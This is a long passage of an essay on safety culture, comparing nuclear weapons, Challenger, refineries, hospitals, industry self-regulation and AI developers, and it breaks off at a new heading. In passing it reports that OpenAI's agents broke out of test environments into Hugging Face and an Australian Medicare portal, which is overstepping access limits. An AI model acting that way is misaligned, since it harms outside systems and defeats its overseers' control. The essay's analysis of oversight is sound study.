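The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a harder test of Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons, which had an apparently excellent safety record, with no accidental nuclear explosion or accidental war. This was the case where high-reliability methods were most likely to have worked.

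Sagan found records in formerly classified archives of armed bombers that had strayed into Soviet radar cover, and of officers who had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. The wrong alarm rang at Volk Field in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

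The alarm was supposed to make the bases safer. Sagan devoted a chapter to another such safeguard, at Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to detect Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby so that, if the station went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. On 21 January 1968 a fire forced the crew to bail out, and the bomber, carrying four nuclear bombs, crashed a few miles from the station. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both the station and the aircraft meant to check on it, as they would in a real attack, so the backup had created a new way to start a war by mistake. The United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the next day, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

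Secrecy made it hard to learn from such events. In a review of a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, Blair (2014) noted that Schlosser had obtained a document listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968, 32 of them serious accidents. For years the military's official total was also no more than 32. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), he said that the official list contained mistakes and left out important events. Military units had reasons to hide accidents from their superiors as well as from the Soviet Union, and Sagan found bomber crashes that had disappeared from the official histories.

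None of those weapons produced a nuclear explosion, which *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* attributes partly to safety devices. Sagan's evidence shows that luck also played a part, though nobody can say how large.

### How NASA learned to accept damaged seals

Perrow did not count Challenger as a normal accident, because one part failed and he thought people could clearly have prevented it. Diane Vaughan spent years studying why capable people had kept flying the shuttle with that part. She concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had begun by expecting to find that they had knowingly broken them to stay on schedule.

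The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas, the second as a backup. The designers had not expected the gas to damage either ring. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, the gas eroded one of them by about a twentieth of an inch. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, tested deliberately damaged rings and found that they still sealed with nearly twice as much rubber missing. They recorded the problem as an acceptable risk and explained why, as the procedures required.

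Damage became common in 1984, but it stayed within the tested limit. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past the first ring in two joints. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA then made the joint a formal bar to launching, but waived the bar before each later flight while engineers worked on a new design. Vaughan at first took these waivers for violations, but the rules provided for them. Because each decision relied on the flights before it, by 1985 people were used to a defect that would have alarmed everyone in 1981.

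On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger was below freezing. On a conference call, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers objected that gas had also leaked on one of the warmest flights. The engineers had put their charts together in a few hours and could not prove that cold caused the leaks. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves, and a senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

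Vaughan thought that NASA's respect for hard data helped cause the disaster. The engineers had good reason to worry but lacked the numbers that a launch review required, and they had no accepted way to press their objection without them. On an aircraft carrier, a sailor can stop a launch on suspicion alone. Others blame the schedule more. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the official inquiry and complained that people altered the criteria so that flights could go ahead on time. He also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

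### Do the two theories contradict each other?

The Berkeley researchers could reply that they had only asked how some organisations had so few accidents, and had never promised an end to them. They also had an answer to Perrow's puzzle about central control, since aircraft carrier crews switched between following rank and deferring to skill as the pace of operations changed.

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the two sides focused on different systems. Two of the three organisations the Berkeley group first studied were a power grid and air traffic control. Perrow placed power grids among the systems with predictable interactions, and thought that rules keeping aircraft apart had made air traffic less tightly coupled. Their good records therefore do not contradict his theory. The theories do conflict over nuclear power stations such as Diablo Canyon, which the group studied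 later, and over nuclear weapons, where Sagan thought Perrow's theory explained the near misses better.

A clean record, even over forty years, cannot show which theory is right, because Perrow expects normal accidents to be rare and the Berkeley group expects careful organisations to have few accidents. Near misses are more informative, but sceptics and optimists can still disagree about whether luck or a safeguard prevented each accident.

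The practical dispute is whether adding safeguards helps. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) side with the engineer Nancy Leveson, who thinks a new control can help if its designers derive it from a model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. At Thule, such a model would have had to include the possibility of the bomber crashing into the radar. Removing the hazard is better than adding a control, because it makes the system simpler as well as safer.

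Perrow's own examples also weaken the claim that culture cannot prevent the worst accidents. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. Bhopal and Chernobyl killed far more people, and he considered both avoidable. He thought most accidents came from ordinary failures that organisations could have prevented but did not, often because of pressure to produce. But he had good reason not to trust a clean record. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that could have been as deadly if the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby had been different.

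### Two papers about AI

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI developers. They describe four mechanisms, drawn from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who want to wait have to prove the danger.
- False assurance from past success lets an uneventful release count as evidence that the next one will be safe.
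- Structural secrecy keeps bad news from people who could act on it, because departments and layers of management separate them. Nobody has to hide anything.
- Erosion of independent oversight leaves companies checking themselves.

They find all four among frontier developers, and conclude that a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster.

Barkett and colleagues describe their paper as "conceptual rather than empirical". They cite the Hugging Face attack and the safety researchers who resigned in protest, but concede that the resignations are also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They chose historical cases that ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often organisations under the same pressures avoid it. Perrow similarly complained that accident inquiries rarely look at plants where the same conditions existed and nothing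 happened. The paper's argument about AI therefore rests mostly on analogy, though Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to test it.

Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were well known beforehand, but that people failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They list six lessons that AI developers have not learned. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and leave users or operators to take the blame.

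Kroll and colleagues take some of their evidence from AI. One American healthcare model used the cost of past treatment to estimate how ill patients were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, although its developers had been looking out for bias. The failure is documented, but we can learn little from it about training frontier models, and Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical future systems. Their history is also careless in places. They count the submarine Scorpion as a loss under SUBSAFE, although the Navy said it was never certified. They write that investigators found no departure from procedure at Chernobyl, but the 1992 report still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot.

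Kroll and colleagues' best example is a successful practice, the "error budget". Large internet companies often allow each service a set amount of downtime. Once engineers have used it up, they hold back new features. Executives can overrule this, but must then go through a formal review of what happened. Kroll and colleagues say error budgets work because leaders commit to the limit before they know which launch it will delay.

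### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic made a commitment of this kind in 2023, when it said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, the company would pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk.

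Anthropic argued that if it paused development alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Critics thought Anthropic was dropping a safety rule because the rule had become bad for business. Semafor's headline said Anthropic was easing restrictions "to avoid slowing development", and the newsletter Transformer called the change "the end of voluntary pauses".

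Barkett and colleagues propose a test for such changes. Revisions should follow new safety information if a company is learning, but follow competitors' actions and become more permissive in wording if it is normalising deviance. The February change fits the second pattern, since Anthropic cited competitors to explain it. But one revision is weak evidence, and the test needs a series of revisions from several companies. A company that sincerely believed a lone pause would be dangerous would also have made this change.

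The comparison with Challenger is also imperfect because NASA's engineers lowered their standard in small steps without noticing. Anthropic publicly announced that it was lowering one and gave its reasons, which outsiders can at least dispute. That looks more like a calculated risk than the normalisation of deviance.

Anthropic has still chosen to pause or delay some training since then. But Kroll and colleagues think what matters is whether an organisation has agreed in advance to treat a concern as decisive, so that staff do not have to win the argument each time. Under the new policy, an Anthropic engineer who wants a pause while a competitor is close behind would have to persuade the company afresh.

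## Does a stronger safety culture reduce accidents?

Even Perrow thought organisations could prevent most accidents. If so, companies that pay more attention to safety ought to have fewer of them. This is hard to check because both safety culture and accidents are difficult to measure.

### Measuring a habit

Researchers usually begin with a questionnaire, which measures only the safety climate. Careful researchers then interview people and watch them work. The FAA surveyed its own safety office, which certifies aircraft, pilots and airlines. In 2022 it used a general questionnaire about working styles, and only 30 per cent of staff replied. Some staff could not see how the questions related to their jobs. For 2023 the FAA wrote more than 80 questions about ten traits of a good safety culture, such as whether people feel free to raise concerns. It gave each person a random 20, which took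 about eight minutes, and the response rate rose to 37 per cent.

The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reports that officials concluded from a survey that staff felt able to speak up without fear of retribution. That conclusion is generous, because nearly two-thirds of the staff did not respond, and people who are afraid to report a fault may also be afraid to answer a survey. The NRC, the nuclear regulator, gets replies from at least 70 per cent of its employees.

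The National Academies, which advise the American government, consider survey scores the least important part of an assessment. They value surveys mainly for starting conversations between managers and staff. An interviewer can ask a mechanic when he last stopped a job and how his supervisor responded, which is more revealing than a score out of five. But different interviewers' impressions of different plants are hard to compare, so most of the research relies on scores.

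### How long it would take to see an effect

Suppose that an ordinary plant has a severe accident once in 1,000 years of operation, and that a better culture halves the rate. A researcher could compare a group of plants that have the better culture with an equal group that don't. If the ordinary group has *n* accidents, the other should have about *n*/2, a gap of *n*/2. Accidents happen irregularly, so chance alone would make the gap vary, with a standard deviation of about √(1.5*n*). By convention, a study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. That requires a gap of about 2.8 standard deviations:

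*n*/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5*n*), which gives *n* ≈ 47

At one accident per 1,000 plant-years, it takes 47,000 plant-years to have 47 accidents, and the researcher needs that many plant-years in each group. The United States has fewer than a hundred working reactors, so if half of them had the better culture, the comparison would take about a thousand years. The world's nuclear power reactors have run for a total of only about 20,000 reactor-years since the 1950s.

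The improvements that followed SUBSAFE and the American airlines' safety programme were visible within decades because submarines had been sinking often and airlines make millions of flights. Elsewhere, researchers have to study smaller, more frequent events. For an event that happens about once a year at each plant, 47 plant-years in each group are enough for a comparison. Researchers then have to assume that whatever prevents the small events also prevents the large ones.

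### Surveys and injuries

In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues combined 90 studies of workplace safety. Employees' answers about safety climate, averaged across a team or site, had a correlation of −0.39 with accidents or injuries, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation for individual employees' answers was −0.14. The average is probably the better measure of a shared habit, because one person's bad mood affects it less. A correlation of −0.39 is fairly strong for this sort of research, but it leaves about 85 per cent of the variation in injuries unexplained.

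A correlation between safety climate and injuries also does not show which came first. Employees who have just seen a colleague injured will probably think less of their company's commitment to safety. In 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies in which the survey predicted later injuries from those in which injuries predicted later survey results. Across 32 studies, injuries predicted survey results better than the survey predicted injuries. The correlation with the climate of the whole organisation was around −0.3 when injuries came first and nearer −0.2 when the survey did. Some questionnaires also included questions about matters other than safety climate, which inflated the correlation. Even so, a better safety climate still predicted fewer injuries, and the best predictor was whether employees thought managers were committed to safety.

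An experiment in which researchers changed supervisors' habits and then counted injuries gives stronger evidence of cause. In 2002 Dov Zohar, an Israeli psychologist, reported on a trial at a maintenance centre where researchers regularly asked workers how often their supervisors talked to them about safety. Some supervisors received the results every week, and their managers saw them too. These supervisors began to discuss safety more often, their teams had fewer minor injuries, and more of their workers wore earplugs. Teams whose supervisors got no feedback did not change. The trial was small, and the injuries were minor.

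The most relevant study of high-hazard plants is a survey of the American nuclear industry, published in 2014 by Stephanie Morrow and Valerie Barnes of the NRC and Kenneth Koves of INPO, the industry's own inspectorate. Nearly 2,900 employees at 63 sites, almost every nuclear site in the country, answered questions about safety culture. Morrow and her colleagues compared the answers with each plant's record, including unexpected shutdowns and inspection findings. Sites with better scores tended to have better records at the time of the survey. The evidence linking scores to later performance was more tentative.

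With only 63 sites, a correlation weaker than about 0.25 is hard to tell from chance. The study also compared several aspects of culture with several measures of performance, so a few of its results could be flukes. Inspection findings are not fully independent of culture, because an inspector who thinks a plant is badly run may look harder for faults. None of the plants had a meltdown, so the study provides no direct evidence about meltdowns.

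### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, near Houston, were restarting a unit that processed petrol ingredients. They overfilled a distillation tower while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. Hot, flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack and its vapour exploded. The explosion killed fifteen contractors in or near temporary trailers that the company had placed close to the unit, and injured about 180 other people.

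BP then asked James Baker, a former secretary of state, to lead a review of its five American refineries. His panel reported in January 2007 that the company had taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The low rates had made managers more confident about process safety, which they did not measure. A refinery can reduce personal injuries with handrails and gloves even if nobody checks the gauge on a tower.

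A culture assessment had found signs of danger that the injury rate did not show. In late 2004 the refinery's manager had hired consultants, who surveyed more than 1,000 workers and interviewed over 100. They reported in January 2005 that many workers feared a catastrophe. This supports surveying workers, but it doesn't show how well such surveys predict accidents, because investigators had no reason to look for surveys from refineries where workers were just as afraid and no explosion occurred.

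The Texas City explosion also shows that the meta-analyses are limited as evidence about disasters. Most of the injuries they covered were the kind BP was already reducing before the explosion. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting process safety events, including leaks that hurt nobody. A study comparing safety culture with those events would be far more useful than another study of injuries such as sprains.

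### Hospitals that copied aircraft carriers

Hospitals harm patients often enough for researchers to detect a change in the rate within a few years. In the 2000s, many hospitals began to copy high-reliability organisations. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, argued for this approach on behalf of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, but acknowledged that no hospital had yet achieved consistent excellence throughout.

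One hospital reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years, a claim that the forum post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* calls hard to believe. The hospital counted an event only if staff had departed from the standard of care and the patient had suffered more than minor temporary harm. Staff first had to report the event, and a specialist in the risk department then decided whether it needed investigation. Doctors had no formal training in reporting and mostly told the nurses about events. The number could therefore have fallen because patients were safer, staff reported less, or the department had become stricter about what it counted.

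A 2026 review, *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, included only eight studies. The largest improvement it describes was in a group of children's hospitals, which reduced some kinds of hospital-acquired harm by as much as 71 per cent and serious safety events by 32 per cent. But the hospitals had also adopted specific routines for preventing each kind of infection, so it is hard to know how much the culture contributed.

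*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021) compared hospitals within the same group. Of the 95 sites invited, 25 produced usable results.

| What the hospital scored itself on | Odds ratio for serious harm | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Culture of safety | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.95 |
| Leadership | 0.97 | 0.70 to 1.33 |
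| All high-reliability practices combined | 0.91 | 0.78 to 1.05 |

An odds ratio below 1 means that a higher score went with less harm. Only the culture score was clearly linked to less harm. The combined score, which is meant to measure how close a hospital is to high reliability, was not. This is mildly encouraging about culture but rather discouraging about the programme as a whole. However, researchers tested several scores at 25 hospitals that had volunteered, so one score may well look good by chance.

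The Safer Patients Initiative trained hospital leaders and staff in England to improve safety. In 2011 Amirta Benning and colleagues compared nine participating hospitals with nine similar ones outside the programme. Care improved in many respects at the participating hospitals, but it improved about as much at the others. Without the comparison hospitals, the evaluators would probably have credited the programme with an improvement that was happening across the health service. Hospitals also tend to start such programmes after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do.

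### What caution costs

If a stronger safety culture brings more checks and approvals, it also raises costs. Britain is now debating whether its nuclear industry is too cautious in this way. John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the country's competition authority, told the government in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and blamed regulation for much of this. He thought officials and companies protected themselves with procedure because the system punished failure but could not reward success. His taskforce made 47 recommendations. It said it did not intend to weaken safety and expected simpler processes to improve it.

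In March 2026 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rachel Reeves, asked the whole nuclear industry to change its culture. In *Chancellor letter to nuclear regulators and industry* (Reeves, 2026), she told regulators and companies that delay "carries its own risks". She asked them to take a "more proportionate approach" to risks already within legal limits, and to reply within six months. She promised to give the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, a secondary duty to support growth, energy and national security. According to Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, boards must track "cultural indicators" and commission independent assessments of their performance.

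Reeves is right that delay harms people. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, it burned more coal, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Slow approvals can also leave old nuclear waste in decaying buildings for longer. In *A challenge to the whole industry*, the Nuclear Industry Association accepted that companies were partly to blame for a culture in which people expected projects to be slow and costly.

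The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), replied in September. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that ONR had revised its guidance so that companies could write clearer and more proportionate safety cases, and had set up a forum of chief executives to tackle unnecessary delay. The forum sent a reply to the new Chancellor, John Healey, on 12 November. According to ONR's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026), companies were already replacing some large periodic reviews with continuous checking and removing duplicated safety processes. Twelve organisations signed the reply, including the builders of the Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C power stations.

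Mike Finnerty, who is both ONR's chief executive and Britain's chief nuclear inspector, signed the letter. In *Former nuclear chief inspector ‘uncomfortable’ with letter sent to chancellor*, Pashby (2026) reported that Sam Harbison, who once held the equivalent inspector's post, said this made him "very uncomfortable". He did not believe a regulator could share a purpose with the industry it regulated. The government had also moved responsibility for sponsoring ONR to the energy department, which promotes nuclear power. A year earlier, ONR's chair had told a parliamentary committee that she thought keeping the regulator under a different department helped protect its independence. Ministers say the move does not affect ONR's legal powers or decisions.

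Other critics dispute the evidence behind the reset. A coalition of 25 civil society groups said the taskforce's interim proposals "lacked credibility and rigour", according to Salisbury CND's *Paul Dorfman on Bonfire of Red Tape*. D&S IFCA, a fisheries and conservation authority in south-west England, said the review relied heavily on flawed evidence about Hinkley Point C.

ONR's annual report, published in October, gave some support to both sides. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), the industry was safe and secure, but leadership improvements had not yet taken hold, and the Hartlepool power station needed significantly more regulatory attention than usual. It seems unlikely that Hartlepool's main problem was too much caution.

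If the reset saves money, the government will know within a few years, but Britain's nine working reactors could run for decades without a severe accident even if the reset had doubled the risk of one. The independent assessments should therefore examine decisions as well as attitudes. Assessors could sample the safety checks that companies removed and find out what each one had caught in the past ten years. If a check had never caught anything and repeated another one, the taskforce was probably right about it.

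### Grading AI companies

The best-known attempt to compare AI developers is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or lower. A panel of outside experts gave the grades after reviewing 35 indicators, such as whether a company had published its whistleblowing policy and how it tested models for dangerous abilities. The evidence came from public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire.

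Edgar Schein, whose advice on culture the nuclear industry uses, distinguished the visible signs of an organisation's culture, such as reward systems, from the values it professes and the assumptions its members share. The index mostly covers visible signs and professed values. It can usefully penalise a company that has no policy, but it can hardly show whether managers follow a policy when a launch is late. OpenAI had one of the two highest grades about seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The grade gave little idea of how the company sealed its test environments, though one accident does not discredit a grade, particularly as a developer that tests more powerful agents has more opportunities for an accident.

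The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI comes closer to practice. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code suggests some signs of one:

- Leaders set the tone, and staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- Those who assess risk have enough independence, and their incentives do not encourage excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.
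- People use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who uses it.

These are sensible things to look for, but the code leaves the survey to the company and sets neither the questions nor a minimum response rate. The FAA's experience suggests that both matter. Employees of AI companies may also own shares that would lose value if the regulator disliked the answers. An outside body should ask every company's employees the same questions and publish how many people replied.

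Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically assess slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture in depth, with extra reviews after a serious incident or a major release. An auditor could list every launch and large training run in the past year, then ask who had objected, who had overruled them and on what grounds. She could also check how long known faults in monitoring had gone unfixed. Staff might still tell her what the company wanted her to hear, but dated records are harder to alter than stated opinions.

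Incident counts would be a less reliable measure of safety than they seem, because they also depend on how thoroughly a developer looks. OpenAI found its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal only by reviewing billions of old runs. A developer that had never looked would have reported nothing and appeared safer. A count therefore needs to come with an estimate of the share of incidents the company would have detected. For the first few years, a rising count may be a good sign, since it may reflect better detection.

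### Data that would settle it

A convincing test would need many refineries or chemical plants that had agreed to adopt the same programme. Researchers would choose at random which plants started first, survey staff before anything changed, and have outsiders count leaks by a definition fixed in advance. If a plant has a serious leak about once in ten years, then by the earlier calculation each group would need 470 plant-years, or 94 plants for five years. A regulator or an industry body could organise this. The test would not measure explosions, but a programme that failed to reduce leaks would be unlikely to prevent them.

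There are too few frontier AI developers for a comparison between companies, but each one has many teams and runs many tests. A developer could introduce a new practice, such as giving every engineer the authority to halt a test, in a randomly chosen half of its teams. It could then plant harmless faults, such as an unapproved route from a test environment to a dummy server, and record how long each team took to notice and report them. Outsiders would have to choose the faults and hold the results, because otherwise the company could make the faults easy to find.

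## Does self-regulation work without a government behind it?

An industry body that ran tests like these would be judging the companies that fund it. Members might respond to a bad result out of embarrassment, as nuclear executives do when their plants get a low rating, but those executives also know that the NRC can close a plant. Other industries have policed themselves under varying degrees of government pressure, and their records give some idea of how much that pressure matters.

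### Bhopal and Responsible Care

Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. The water set off a reaction that heated the liquid until it burst out of a vent as gas. Managers had switched off the tank's refrigeration. A tower for burning escaping gas was out of service, and the equipment for neutralising it could not handle a leak this large. The gas drifted over crowded settlements while people slept. Indian officials eventually recorded more than 5,000 deaths, and campaigners put the number above 20,000. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while others blamed careless washing of pipes. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million in 1989.

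In August 1985, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to the hospital. The next year, Congress required companies to publish how much of each toxic chemical they released. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later described the industry's fear of "an avalanche of regulation". Jennifer Nash, who studied environmental codes in several industries, found that trade associations imposed such codes only where the public distrusted the industry or thought it inherently unsafe.

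The Canadian chemical association started Responsible Care in 1985, and its American counterpart adopted it in 1988. American members had to accept six codes, containing more than 100 practices between them:

- Community awareness and emergency response: tell neighbours about the dangers and plan for accidents with them.
- Process safety: prevent fires, explosions and releases.
- Pollution prevention: reduce waste and emissions.
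- Distribution: move chemicals safely by road, rail and water.
- Employee health and safety: protect people working at the plant.
- Product stewardship: consider what happens to a chemical after a customer buys it.

Each company graded its own progress every year, and the public saw only combined figures. The association could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but it relied on persuasion and on meetings where executives compared progress. Canada's scheme was stricter. From the early 1990s, it sent teams that included outsiders to check on companies. *Voluntary Codes* notes that in many other countries, a company could belong to the national association without adopting Responsible Care.

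A self-regulation scheme can attract companies with poor records, because they have the most to gain from a good name. Lenox (2004) discusses this problem, known as adverse selection, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Other members can free-ride by leaving the expensive improvements to their competitors. Cunningham (1994) found such collective-action problems in Responsible Care in *Policing Pollution*, a report for an Australian government research council.

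### More pollution, fewer accidents

The law requiring companies to publish their toxic releases let researchers check whether self-regulation worked. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, estimated normal releases for a plant of that size and type, and tracked the difference over about a decade. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The trade association replied that it had since replaced the old codes with a modern management system.

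Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the companies that join differ from those that don't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants as a factor that could influence its decision to join without itself affecting pollution at the plant under study. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of progress.

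The same researchers found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants over the same years. To isolate the effect of membership, they this time used pollution regulators' pressure on the parent company, which made the company more likely to join but was assumed not to affect accidents at a particular plant. Membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent.

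Both findings can be true. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops production and attracts television coverage, so a manager has a selfish reason to follow a good process safety code. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) puts the losses from American chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. But most of the pollution was legal and cost the company little, and the people who breathed it could rarely show that it had made them ill. Members may have improved where the codes told them how to protect their own interests, and used the programme's good reputation to deflect scrutiny elsewhere.

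The size of the accident result is less certain than its direction. If pressure from pollution regulators also made a company run its plants more carefully, the estimated effect of Responsible Care would include improvements the regulators had caused. A 69 per cent reduction is large for a programme with no real penalties, so it is reasonable to suspect that something else caused part of it.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) contrast the poor results for Responsible Care with studies that found another voluntary pollution programme quite effective. In that programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals, many of which were already due to face compulsory limits. Joining was voluntary, but the companies knew that the government would probably force cuts if too few of them joined.

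In 2005, seventeen years after adopting Responsible Care, the American association made independent certification compulsory for every member. The pollution and accident studies all cover earlier years, so they describe the weaker version of the programme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says his work with Lenox helped bring about the improvement. He thinks effective programmes usually have third-party checks, along with campaigners or a threat of regulation to keep members in line.

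### Offshore oil copies half of the nuclear model

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion and oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, two officials from INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, attended a meeting of the presidential commission on the disaster. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* reports that the commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said it might propose a similar body for oil, on top of strong federal regulation. Michael Morris, who ran a utility with a nuclear plant, said such a body would have shared lessons about well pressure long before the accident.

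The commission recommended an industry safety institute in January 2011. It warned against putting the institute inside the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobby, because the same organisation would then be setting safety standards and fighting regulation. Within months, the industry put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside API. Former commission members kept questioning the center's independence, and in 2016 a National Academies committee was still urging the industry to separate it from API.

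The centre shares lessons, publishes combined figures on its members' incidents and accredits auditors. Much of its influence comes from a federal rule adopted in 2013, which requires offshore operators to have accredited outsiders audit their safety management systems and to send the results to the regulator. Membership is not required for drilling, and the centre has no power to stop it.

One oil company's accident could also hurt the others. After the spill, the government halted deepwater drilling for months, even for companies that had nothing to do with the accident. But BP bore most of the cost of its own accident, more than $60 billion. Oil companies lacked the shared liability and insurance pressure that nuclear utilities faced, so the strongest had less reason to spend years inspecting the weakest.

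### What a government adds to the brokers' club

FINRA, the brokers' body that AI developers have taken as a model, has far more power than the offshore centre. American law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to be members, so expulsion puts a firm out of business. FINRA can also fine firms and ban individuals. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can discipline it.

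The SEC had to use that last power against FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Prices on Nasdaq, the stock market the association owned, moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded stocks they studied. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices, from which dealers profited, at 25 cents or more. The SEC investigated, censured the association in 1996 for failing to police its members, and had it commit $100 million to better enforcement. The association had been regulating brokers for more than fifty years, but outsiders found the problem using public price data, and a government agency had to make the association act.

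Even with government backing, the results are mixed. FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru could study every American financial adviser over about a decade. They found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that bodies like FINRA could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about a system that favours a few established companies and their investors.

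### Boeing certifies itself

American law gave the government ample power to regulate aviation, but officials handed much of the checking to the manufacturer. The FAA has long authorised company engineers to check designs on its behalf, because it cannot employ enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner. From 2009 Boeing managed its own unit of these engineers. They represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them and made the decisions about their careers.

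Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor showed it climbing too steeply. Boeing later made the software much more powerful. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and they left most of the detailed checking to Boeing. A faulty reading from one sensor could trigger the software repeatedly. This contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

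Congressional investigators found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised engineers who answered reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in who could be authorised and made it illegal to interfere with these engineers. The FAA also stopped Boeing from signing off each new 737 MAX as fit to fly, and restored part of that authority only in September 2025. The regulator could therefore punish Boeing, and did so after the crashes that killed 346 people. Before the crashes, it had relied too heavily on people whose employer wanted the aircraft approved quickly.

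### Reactors run for profit

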